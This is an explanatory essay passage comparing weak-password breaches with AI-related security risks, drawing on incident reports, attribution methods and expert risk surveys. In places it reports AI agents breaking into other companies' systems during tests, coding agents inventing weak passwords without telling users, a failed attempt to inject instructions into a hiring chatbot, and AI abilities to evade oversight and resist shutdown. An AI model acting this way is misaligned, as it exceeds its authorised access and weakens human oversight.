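In other cases, a weak login protects the AI system. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a site where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Carroll and Curry (2025) report in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that they entered "123456" as both the username and the password on a login page meant for Paradox.ai's staff, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

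This alone did not give them any applicants' data. They then found that the site numbered every applicant's record and did not check whether a user had the right to open it. They could read other people's names, addresses, phone numbers and chats by changing the number in a request.

The number of people affected is disputed, partly because the two sides count different things. Carroll and Curry write of more than 64 million applicants, which matches the record number of their test application, about 64,185,742. Paradox.ai (2025), in *Responsible Security Update*, replied that these were records of chats, not job applications, and that most were not tied to a candidate. It added that the two researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details. McDonald's also stressed the figure of five, according to Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity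 Today*. An intruder could therefore have opened roughly 64 million records, while the researchers opened the details of five people. The number of people exposed is somewhere in between, and Paradox.ai's statement does not give it.

The McHire case is a poor example of a danger from AI. Carroll and Curry tried to manipulate the chatbot with their own instructions and failed, apparently because it had only preset replies. A plain web form that stored its records the same way would have exposed them just as badly. The password mattered more, but it was not the only cause. According to the researchers, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the second weakness. A strong password on the test account would have kept strangers out, but people who already had a login at some restaurant could still have reached the records.

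Nobody had used the test account since 2019, and Paradox.ai had missed it in its own security tests. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted by Communications of the ACM, says default logins often remain because the customer and the supplier each assume the other will remove them.

### Weak passwords and leaked secrets from AI tools

AI can also create the everyday weaknesses that attackers exploit. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, but a good password should be hard to predict. In *Vibe Password Generation*, Irregular (the security firm that built Anthropic's misconfigured exercises) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

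Irregular measured the passwords' strength in bits of entropy. If a character *i* appears with probability pᵢ, the entropy of one position in the password is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A character chosen uniformly at random from 70 possibilities has log₂ 70, or about 6.13, bits of entropy, so 16 such characters have about 98 bits. More than half of Claude's passwords began with the same letter, which left the first character with only 2.08 bits, and the whole password had an estimated 27 bits. Each bit doubles the number of guesses, so 27 bits correspond to about 134 million guesses. An attacker who had stolen the hash and could make ten billion guesses a second would try that many in about a hundredth of a second, compared with roughly a trillion years for 98 bits. Irregular estimated that one 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits, while a random one would have more than 120.

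Entropy understates the problem here because it is an average. If an attacker knows that a password came from this model and this request, guessing the model's most common answer works 36% of the time, and a limit of 100 attempts would be no protection. But the attacker would have to suspect which model produced the password. Otherwise, the password is as hard to guess as it looks. Irregular found fragments typical of such passwords in dozens of places on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, but describes no break-in that began with such a password.

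A password made up by an AI model is stronger than "123456" but weaker than one from a password manager, so whether it leaves a user worse off depends on what they would have used otherwise. The clearer danger comes from coding agents, which sometimes make up passwords during a larger job without telling the user. These agents could easily avoid weak passwords by running a proper random generator. Newer versions usually did so when Irregular asked them to "generate" a password, but sometimes didn't when it asked them to "suggest" one.

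Strong passwords can also leak. Programmers often write passwords and access keys, which the industry calls secrets, directly into their code and then publish it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaks rose because the number of commits, or saved changes to code, grew by 43% over the same period. The number of new secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

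Commits that programmers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret 3.2% of the time, against 1.5% for all public commits. This comparison has several weaknesses. For much of the year, commits made with Claude Code were about twice as long as others, so the rate per line of code may have been similar. Programmers also decide what to publish, and GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool. The gap did not last, either. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. (An average of 3.2% for the year cannot exceed a peak of 3.1%, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two figures differently.)

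AI has a more lasting effect when it adds to the secrets that can leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way to connect AI tools to other services, and confirmed that 2,117 of them still worked. Popular setup guides had told users to put their keys in these files. A working key can stay useful to a thief for years. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

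### Causes that are sufficient only together

Epidemiologists faced the problem of overlapping causes long before security analysts did, because most diseases need several causes at once. *Educational note* quotes Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model, which defines a cause as any act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits", alone or with other causes, the events that lead to an effect. This definition covers both the attacker who initiates a break-in and the weak password that permits it.

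*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a combination of component causes that is enough to produce an effect. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that the effect would not occur if any one component of that combination were missing. Drinking contaminated water, for example, is part of every combination that leads to cholera, but it is not enough on its own. For one of the FortiGate logins, the combination was an exposed management page, a weak password, no second factor and someone who tried the password. A break-in through an unpatched server has a different combination of causes, and the password may not be one of them.

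When several causes are all needed to produce an effect, the entire effect can be attributed to each of them. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of them is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible, and the five shares add up to 500%.

The same thing happens with an attributable share, the part of all incidents that would not have happened if one cause had been absent. Take 100 breaches, again with invented numbers:

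| What the breach needed | Breaches |
|---|---|
| A weak password but not AI | 20 |
| AI but not a weak password | 10 |
| Both a weak password and AI | 20 |
| Neither | 50 |

Without weak passwords, 40 of the 100 breaches would not have happened, so the share attributable to passwords is 40%. Without AI, 30 would not have happened, so its share is 30%. Removing both would prevent 50 breaches, not 70, because the 20 that needed both count toward each share. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives a medical example in which such shares add up to more than 100%. Of 35 hypothetical cases of disease, removing smoking would prevent 30 (86%) and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, misprinted in the article as 61%), for a total of 157%.

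Rothman and Greenland point out that a cause's share also depends on the prevalence of the causes it combines with. Suppose that MFA had prevented half of the 20 breaches that needed both causes. Removing AI would then prevent 20 breaches instead of 30, even though the AI tools would be as capable as before. A figure for "the risk from AI" therefore depends partly on how secure people's logins are.

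Real breaches are hard to sort into a table like this. Verizon and Mandiant record how intruders got in, but that isn't enough to tell whether the intruders would have failed without AI. Even in the FortiGate campaign, where investigators could read the attacker's own files, the answer is different for a single login than for the whole campaign.

### Dividing the total between passwords and AI

Dividing the 50 preventable breaches among their causes requires a rule for the 20 that overlap. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Each cause's share is the average number of additional breaches prevented by removing it, taken over every order in which the causes could be removed.

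| Order of removal | Prevented by removing passwords | Prevented by removing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords first | 40 | 10 |
| AI first | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The rule assigns (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 breaches to passwords and (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 to AI. With two causes, it splits the shared breaches equally, so 10 of the 20 are assigned to each.

Such a division is useful for allocating costs but is a poor guide to how many breaches a fix would prevent. If an insurer had to charge the costs of the 50 breaches to two budgets, one for logins and one for AI, a split of 30 to 20 would cover the total without charging anything twice. But a company that fixes its passwords first prevents 40 breaches, not 30, and if it then removes AI as well, it prevents another 10, not 20. The choice between fixes also depends on what they cost.

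The result can change when someone describes the same breaches in more detail. Suppose that all 40 password breaches also needed a missing second factor, and that the analyst now lists this as a cause of its own. The 20 breaches that did not need AI are split between two causes, and the 20 that did are split among three:

weak password: 20/2 + 20/3 ≈ 16.7

missing second factor: 20/2 + 20/3 ≈ 16.7

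AI: 10 + 20/3 ≈ 16.7

Passwords led AI by 30 to 20 before, and now the two are level. The breaches are the same, and only the number of names for the everyday failures has changed. An analyst could move the result the other way by listing "AI-written tools" and "AI-written plans" separately.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a different way to make the shares add up to 100%. It assigns weights to classes of combinations rather than to single causes. For the invented breaches, this means reporting the first table unchanged: 20% for passwords without AI, 10% for AI without passwords, 20% for both and 50% for neither. This does not rank the two causes, but it shows the overlap and lets a reader work out the effect of fixing either one.

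### Whether fixing passwords removes the AI threat

In the example, fixing weak passwords prevents 20 of the 30 breaches that needed AI, or two thirds. This assumes that an attacker who fails at the login gives up. If the attacker would have found another way in, fixing the password would not have prevented the breach, even though the password was part of how it happened.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* refers to a distinction in epidemiology that Greenland and Robins drew between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the cause, and etiologic cases, in which the cause played a part whether or not something else would have produced the same result. Breach reports count something like etiologic cases. They record that an intruder used a password, which readers can easily misread as meaning that a better password would have kept the intruder out.

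Suppose, then, that the intruders in 40 of the 100 breaches used a weak password but did not all need one. Once the passwords are fixed, half of those with AI and a tenth of those without it get in some other way. Of the 20 AI-assisted breaches that used a weak password, 10 still happen, and so do 2 of the other 20. The fix prevents 28 breaches instead of 40. Of all 30 AI-assisted breaches, 20 remain, so the fix prevents only a third of them. The result depends mostly on how easily attackers can switch to another method, and AI may make switching easier.

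According to AWS, the FortiGate attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. The attacker's own notes recorded repeated failures against patched services and closed ports, and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". If a company has a good login with a second factor, that is probably enough to end this kind of attacker's attempt on it, whatever AI tools the attacker has.

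A company that improves its logins doesn't necessarily end the campaign. When the FortiGate attacker met better defences, they looked for an easier victim. One company's improvement may thus pass the attack on to another, so the total risk falls by less than that company's own risk. If most companies made the same improvement, an attacker of this kind would run short of victims. Fixing passwords first is therefore sound advice for each company, even where the gain for all companies together is smaller than the advice implies.

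Guan and colleagues, by contrast, built their experimental worm to change methods. When an attack fails, the language model can try a different one, and other copies of the worm can return to the same machine later. Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, yet the worm took over most of the network. Perfect passwords would have blocked one group of attacks, but not those that used software flaws. The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the public descriptions of these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Against this kind of attacker, quick patching matters at least as much as login security.

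Criminals already use routes that need no login. In another case from 2026, AWS linked the Interlock ransomware group to attacks through a flaw in Cisco's software for managing firewalls. The flaw let an outsider run programs on the device without a password, so a better password would have made no difference. In Verizon's figures, software flaws have risen as a way in while logins have fallen. This is weak evidence that attackers are switching, because Verizon also changed its categories and its mix of cases.

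Attackers can also get around a strong password through deception. They are likely to turn to this method because AI already writes personalized phishing emails that get as many clicks as an expert's. Passkeys prevent much of this, but they don't help if an attacker talks the help desk into registering a new device, or if malware steals a session cookie.

Paradox.ai, the company behind the McDonald's chatbot, came close to this last problem. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware on a developer's computer took hundreds of passwords in June 2025, many of them variations on one another. The thieves also got a login cookie for the company's central sign-in system, and its expiry date was six months away. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required MFA since 2020. But Krebs on Security notes that MFA may not stop a thief who has such a cookie.

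A password policy would help even less against two of the AI dangers described earlier. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot has already logged in properly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used software flaws as well as exposed logins, so better login security would have blocked only some of their routes.

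## What an expected-loss figure leaves out

Most break-ins cost their victims modest sums, but a very few cost more than thousands of ordinary ones combined. Analysts call the danger of such rare, very large losses tail risk. An expected-loss figure can include these losses if someone estimates their probability, but people often base that estimate on past records, which usually contain no such loss.

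Suppose that criminals in an invented country cause 1,000 losses of $100,000 every year, and that the country also faces a 1 in 200 chance each year of a single loss of $50 billion. The expected yearly losses are

1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million

1/200 × $50 billion = $250 million

for a total of $350 million, most of it from an event that hardly anyone there will have seen. The chance that ten years pass without the large loss is (199/200)¹⁰, or 95%. The country's records then show an average loss of $100 million a year, less than a third of the true figure. If the large loss happens once in the ten years, the records show an average of $5.1 billion, almost 15 times the true figure. No ten-year record can give the right answer.

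### What ten quiet years rule out

A long period without an event is evidence against a high yearly probability. If the yearly chance of the event is *p*, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of ten years without it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Yearly chance of the event | Chance of ten years without it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 95% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% |
| 1 in 4 | 6% |

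Statisticians commonly reject a yearly chance that would make the record less than 5% likely. By that standard, ten quiet years rule out only yearly chances above about 26%. For longer records, the rule of three puts this limit at roughly 3/*n* for *n* quiet years, so ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 200 would take about 600 quiet years.

Ten years without a disaster should barely change anyone's opinion of the risk. An analyst who starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 200 should still give the second possibility a 49% probability afterward.

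Aviation regulators face the same problem. As Murray and colleagues recount, the US regulator requires that failures severe enough to prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To confirm this from experience alone, airlines would have to fly about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers also estimate how often individual parts fail and use those estimates to calculate the overall rate. Murray and colleagues also mention biological weapons, where the absence of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk.

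Such a limit holds only if the future resembles the past. The record for AI agents is short, and developers replace the underlying models every few months.

### The tail of password failures

Everyday failures also cause very large losses. Change Healthcare passes bills and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to one of its remote-access pages, and nine days later released ransomware. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told a US Senate committee that the page did not have multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, put the attack's cost to the company in 2024 at about $3.1 billion, and estimated that it had affected some 190 million people. That cost is 31,000 times the ordinary loss in the invented country. Witty's account does not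 establish that the password was weak, but a missing second factor is the same kind of everyday failure.

Insurers worry about even larger events. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a hypothetical scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Lloyd's has an interest in the subject because its members sell cyber insurance. The figure measures lost output across whole economies, so it is not comparable with UnitedHealth's own costs. Attackers could also reach a payments system without a weak password, through a software flaw or a bribed employee. Still, the scenario suggests that weak passwords could lead to rare, enormous losses as well as small, frequent ones, so AI is not the only possible source of the rare, enormous kind.

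### Expert estimates of an AI catastrophe

The largest loss that people fear from AI is one after which nobody could regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines such scenarios as ones in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities that could lead to this: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is, with some calling it implausible and others considering it likely enough to take seriously, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*.

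For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant an outcome such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms worldwide. If companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and a 21.0% chance of one from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable measures, both figures fell to 12%.

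The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10% without further measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Spread evenly, that is about 2.1% a year, four times the chance of the large loss in the invented country. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise beliefs, that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, and that biases may have inflated the answers. Their 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts could differ by much more.

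The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much stricter definition. It asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

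| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The gap between 21.5% and 1% for nearly the same period comes largely from the definitions, because $100 billion in damage is a far smaller catastrophe than 800 million deaths. But the two panels also seem to disagree. The institute asked separately about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median forecast for such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 35% among the general public. Experts put a quarter of their probability before 2031, or roughly 16%. Saeri's panel gave each of two risks alone a figure higher than 16%, although its threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Some of the difference may come from harms such as the loss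 of democracy, which only Saeri and colleagues counted.

Even within one survey, the expected loss depends on which average is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in 2023 about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. An expected loss based on the mean would be more than three times one based on the median. At a public discussion of the subject at Harvard University, the self-selected audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% before anyone on stage had spoken.

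AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a median estimate of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because developers train these models on much of the same human writing, so many similar answers may provide little more evidence than one.

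### Whether to multiply such probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that estimates like these are too poorly grounded for a cost-benefit calculation. In their view, a sound probability can come either from a set of similar past events, as when a car insurer counts accidents, or from a precise model, as when a poker player calculates odds from the deck. Neither is available for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates rest on each forecaster's personal judgement, and these judgements often differ by factors of ten or more. The damage and the cost of policies meant to prevent it are just as uncertain.

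Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be exactly zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because nobody doubts that the danger exists and no measurement will settle whether war happens. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals speculative. They argue that people would trust a system with major jobs only after it had done minor ones reliably, and that a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail early.

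The events of 2026 only partly fit this argument. Developers caught agents misbehaving and changed their tests, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the agents had already reached other companies' systems during the tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with such access.

The usual reply to the objection is that leaving a risk out of the sum has the same effect as setting its probability to zero. In the invented country, an analyst who omits the 1 in 200 event reports an expected loss of $100 million, exactly as if the event were impossible. Zero is a personal judgement too, and it is more extreme than almost any forecaster's. The analyst doesn't need a precise number to do better. The large loss outweighs the ordinary ones whenever

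p × $50 billion > $100 million,

that is, whenever its yearly chance is above 1 in 500. People who could never agree on the probability might still agree on which side of 1 in 500 it falls.

This reply weakens as the imagined damage grows. If the loss were $50 trillion, the dividing line would be 1 in 500,000, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish a chance of 1 in 500,000 from 1 in 5 million. Some people consider extinction infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. On that assumption, any probability above zero outweighs every other risk, however common. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such conclusions as absurd. For moderately large losses, then, using a rough probability is better than leaving the risk out, but for the most extreme losses the result mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

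Narayanan and Kapoor would still address the danger through resilience, meaning steps that limit the damage whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, a duty to report incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. A later explanation, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contrasts this with "the false comfort of prediction". A risk can therefore influence policy without being quantified. But the approach has a gap. They acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as the open release of AI models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and whether to accept that trade-off depends on how likely such a system is.

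People disagree about the probabilities partly because they disagree about the technology. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI systems under control without also giving them the right goals. Together, these three claims would give good reason to expect time for corrections, and without them a clean record is less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed.

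### Rates that change

An expected loss based on past years assumes that the coming year will be like them. Victims reported $10.3 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecast for 2025 that relied on the 2022 figure would have been about half the reported total. Part of the increase may have come from victims becoming more willing to report crime.

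The institute's experts expect further growth, and more of it if AI advances quickly:

| AI progress | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The rapid forecast for 2031 is 52% above the slow one. That gap reflects only part of AI's effect, because criminals would also use AI in the slow scenario. Both forecasts imply slower growth than the increase of about 27% a year in reported losses from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, losses would reach roughly $87 billion in 2031. Under rapid progress, the experts give a one in four chance of $93 billion or more, which is above that trend, but the median expert evidently expects something to slow the growth.

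Past rates can also overstate a risk. If most companies adopted passkeys, stolen passwords would cause smaller losses than they did in earlier years. For AI agents, it is unclear whether the rate is rising or falling, because newer models may be safer while companies use many more agents.

### Failures that hit many victims at once

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year, their combined expected loss is $10 million. If the losses are independent, about ten firms will suffer one, and the total will almost certainly be below $25 million. But if all 1,000 firms depend on the same supplier of login software and lose money only when that supplier fails, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that the total is $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million, but an insurer with $50 million in reserve, which would be safe in the first case,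 could go bankrupt in the second.

The attack on Change Healthcare caused losses at many organizations at once. Hospitals and pharmacies lost income, however good their own security was, because a company they all relied on had left one login page without a second factor. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month, 94% reported financial damage. The cracked administrator passwords on Fortinet firewalls also had a common cause, since one early decision about how to store passwords had left tens of thousands of devices exposed.

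AI systems may be even more uniform. If thousands of companies build their agents on one model, they all have that model's flaws at the same time, and a trick that works on one agent could work on all of them. Many accounts also share the same weak password, but an attacker has to find each account, and each owner can change their password separately.

Correlation affects how much evidence past records provide, as well as the damage. If 10,000 unrelated firms go ten years without an incident, their records cover 100,000 firm-years, and the rule of three puts each firm's yearly chance of an incident below about 1 in 33,000. If one event would hit all the firms together, the same records amount to only ten observations.

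It also limits what a reader can do with the survey by Saeri and colleagues. If each of the 18 risks above the line had a chance of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the same development would cause all 18, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined figure, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

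Some harms do not come from a single failure. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about gradual damage, such as growing inequality or the decline of the free press, than about an AI system that seizes power. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their formula works for such diffuse harms, in which one effect leads slowly to another. These harms have no obvious place in an expected-loss table because they involve no clear event for an analyst to count.

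### Losses that nobody can undo

An average is a sensible guide for someone who can absorb a loss. Suppose a firm worth $10 million earns an extra $1 million a year from an AI agent, with a 1 in 20 chance each year that the agent ruins the firm. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, half of what the agent earns, so the calculation favours keeping it. After ten years, though, about 40% of the firms that kept such an agent would have been ruined. An investor with shares in a hundred such firms may be content with the average result, but the employees of a ruined firm cannot recover their loss from the firms that survived.

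Some effects of data breaches are permanent too. Anyone can change a password in a minute, but the Danish authorities cannot make 8.8 million people's identification numbers secret again. They can only make the numbers less useful to a thief. An expected-loss figure can include the cost of that change, but not the fact that the change has to last.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole approach on a definition it quotes, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, the event resembles a very expensive accident, and a money figure is at least meaningful. If it is impossible, people may survive in a world they no longer direct, or may not survive at all. Either outcome is permanent, so better luck in later years could not restore the average.

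Experience is also least informative about irreversible losses. A company can learn from its first break-in and prevent a second, but nobody could learn from human extinction, and no historical record could contain it. So the fact that it has never happened is weaker evidence of safety than a clean record would be for an ordinary accident.

### Dread, novelty, consent and control

People also care about features of a risk other than its average size. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet when asked how many deaths each activity caused in an ordinary year, the two lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest number. They ranked it first partly because they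 thought a bad year could be disastrous.

Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on a list of qualities, and found that the ratings fell into two main groups. The first, which they called dread, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The second covers risks that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The public tended to see hazards that scored high on dread as riskier, and wanted them regulated more strictly. Experts' rankings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely.

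Loss of control over AI would probably score high on both groups of qualities, and a weak password low. People have used passwords for decades, choose their own, and can change them. This may explain why so many people worry about AI but still use passwords like "123456". But whether a risk is voluntary depends on who bears it. The Danes in the population register had no say in the password that a two-person company used, and most had probably never heard of the company, so the breach was as involuntary for them as harm from an AI agent would be.

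Experiments support the view that these reactions are errors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. He draws on a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median student would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Students would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is close to the expected loss. A government that treated dangers as the students treated the shock would spend almost as much on a remote danger as on a nearly certain one.

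Slovic and his colleagues concluded that lay people's views of risk were consistent and reasonable, and richer than those of most technical experts, because lay people considered catastrophic potential and harm to future generations. On this view, measuring risk by expected deaths or dollars is itself a value judgment, because it gives the same weight to a risk that people accept for their own benefit and one that somebody else imposes on them for profit.

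Each side seems right about different qualities. Ignoring the difference between a 1% chance and a 99% chance is an error by almost anyone's standards, even those of the people who make it. Objecting to a risk because nobody asked for one's consent is a moral judgement, and better statistics do not refute it. Novelty is partly a matter of evidence, since a new technology has a short record and its probability of causing harm is less certain. Dread is the hardest to classify, because it can reflect a real chance of catastrophe or only a vivid film. An analyst who has already included the tail, the correlation and the permanence of a loss should be careful about adding weight for dread, because this may count the same features twice.

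### Comparing unlike risks in public

Telling an audience that passwords are more dangerous than AI is a risk comparison, and there is long-standing advice on how such comparisons go wrong. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 2001; first published in 1988) is a manual for chemical plant managers on how to explain emissions to their neighbours. Its section *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks by how likely an audience is to accept them.

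The manual's first rank holds comparisons of the same risk at two times, of a risk with an official standard, and of different estimates of one risk. The second holds comparisons between doing something and not doing it. Comparisons with another cause of the same harm come fourth, and comparisons of unrelated risks come last. The manual's example of a bad comparison is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. The audience hears that a smaller risk must be more acceptable and that people who drive have given up their right to object. Neither claim follows, because people choose to drive, know the danger, and control the car.

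By this ranking, a comparison of break-ins through weak passwords with break-ins carried out with AI belongs in the fourth rank, since weak passwords and AI are both causes of the same harm. A comparison of weak passwords with a permanent loss of control over AI belongs in the fifth. It ignores most of the differences that people care about, and someone worried about AI may take it as an attempt to change the subject. A second-rank comparison, such as expected break-ins with and without MFA, would be easier to defend. The manual also advises speakers to admit their own stake in the matter. Many writers on passwords and AI have one, because their employers sell protection against one risk or the other.

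The advice rests more on experience than on experiments. In a later note, Sandman wrote that research had not confirmed all of the manual's conclusions, though he stood by its warning about the worst comparisons. Slovic, Kraus and Covello commented on one of the first tests of such messages in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). Their main lesson was that writers cannot accurately predict how people will interpret a message, and they recommended testing it on an audience before using it.

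A handout from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (2004) suggests two ways to improve risk comparisons. One is to compare the risks in several respects and admit that their order changes from one respect to another. A speaker might say that stolen and guessed logins have led to far more recorded break-ins than AI agents acting on their own, but that a company can reset a login, while nobody knows how to take back control from an AI system able to resist. The other is to name one risk that is larger and one that is smaller in the same respect. In Verizon's latest figures, for example, fewer recorded breaches began with a login than with a software flaw, but more began with a login than with a live deception such as a phone call.

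## Whether passwords or AI should come first

A company should usually spend its next dollar where it prevents the most loss, which is not always on its largest risk. Most households and firms therefore have good reason to secure their logins and update their software before they pay for protection against AI. This argument weakens once they have made the cheap improvements, and it applies differently to AI laboratories and governments.

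Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million a year through weak passwords and $1 million a year through AI. Introducing MFA would cost $200,000 a year and remove 80% of the password losses. Spending another $200,000 a year would remove 10% of the remaining $2 million. Restricting what the company's AI agents can do would cost $100,000 a year and halve the AI losses.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar |
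|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | $200,000 | $8 million | $40 |
| Restrictions on AI agents | $100,000 | $500,000 | $5 |
| Further password work | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1 |

The company should introduce MFA first and then restrict its agents. Although the $2 million password risk remaining after MFA is twice the AI risk, further password work would save only slightly more than it costs.

This order would stay the same even if the estimate of AI losses were far off. If AI losses are *L* a year, the restrictions prevent *L*/2 for $100,000. They are a better buy than MFA only if *L* is above $8 million, and a worse buy than the further password work only if *L* is below $200,000. A company can therefore decide what to do first even if it cannot tell whether AI will cost it $300,000 or $7 million a year.

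But the budget can change the order. If the supplier sells MFA only as a whole, a company with only $100,000 to spend cannot afford it, so restrictions on agents become the best available choice. The two measures may also overlap. If MFA also stops a fifth of the AI losses, the restrictions prevent $400,000 instead of $500,000 and still rank second.

### The case for everyday security

People who would put everyday security first usually argue that everyday security failures cause most of the harm today, and that the remedies are known and cheap. They usually also argue that these remedies weaken attacks that use AI, and that attention to AI draws effort away from applying them.

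The breach records support the claim about present harm if it refers to everyday failures as a class, but they do not show that weak passwords alone cause most of the harm. Verizon recorded thousands of breaches involving abused logins or software flaws, while the known break-ins by AI agents acting on their own number perhaps a dozen. Many of the software flaws were old. Verizon examined 991 flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, and found that attackers used nearly half of them almost every day. Four in five of the flaws used that often had been public since before 2024.

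### How well MFA works

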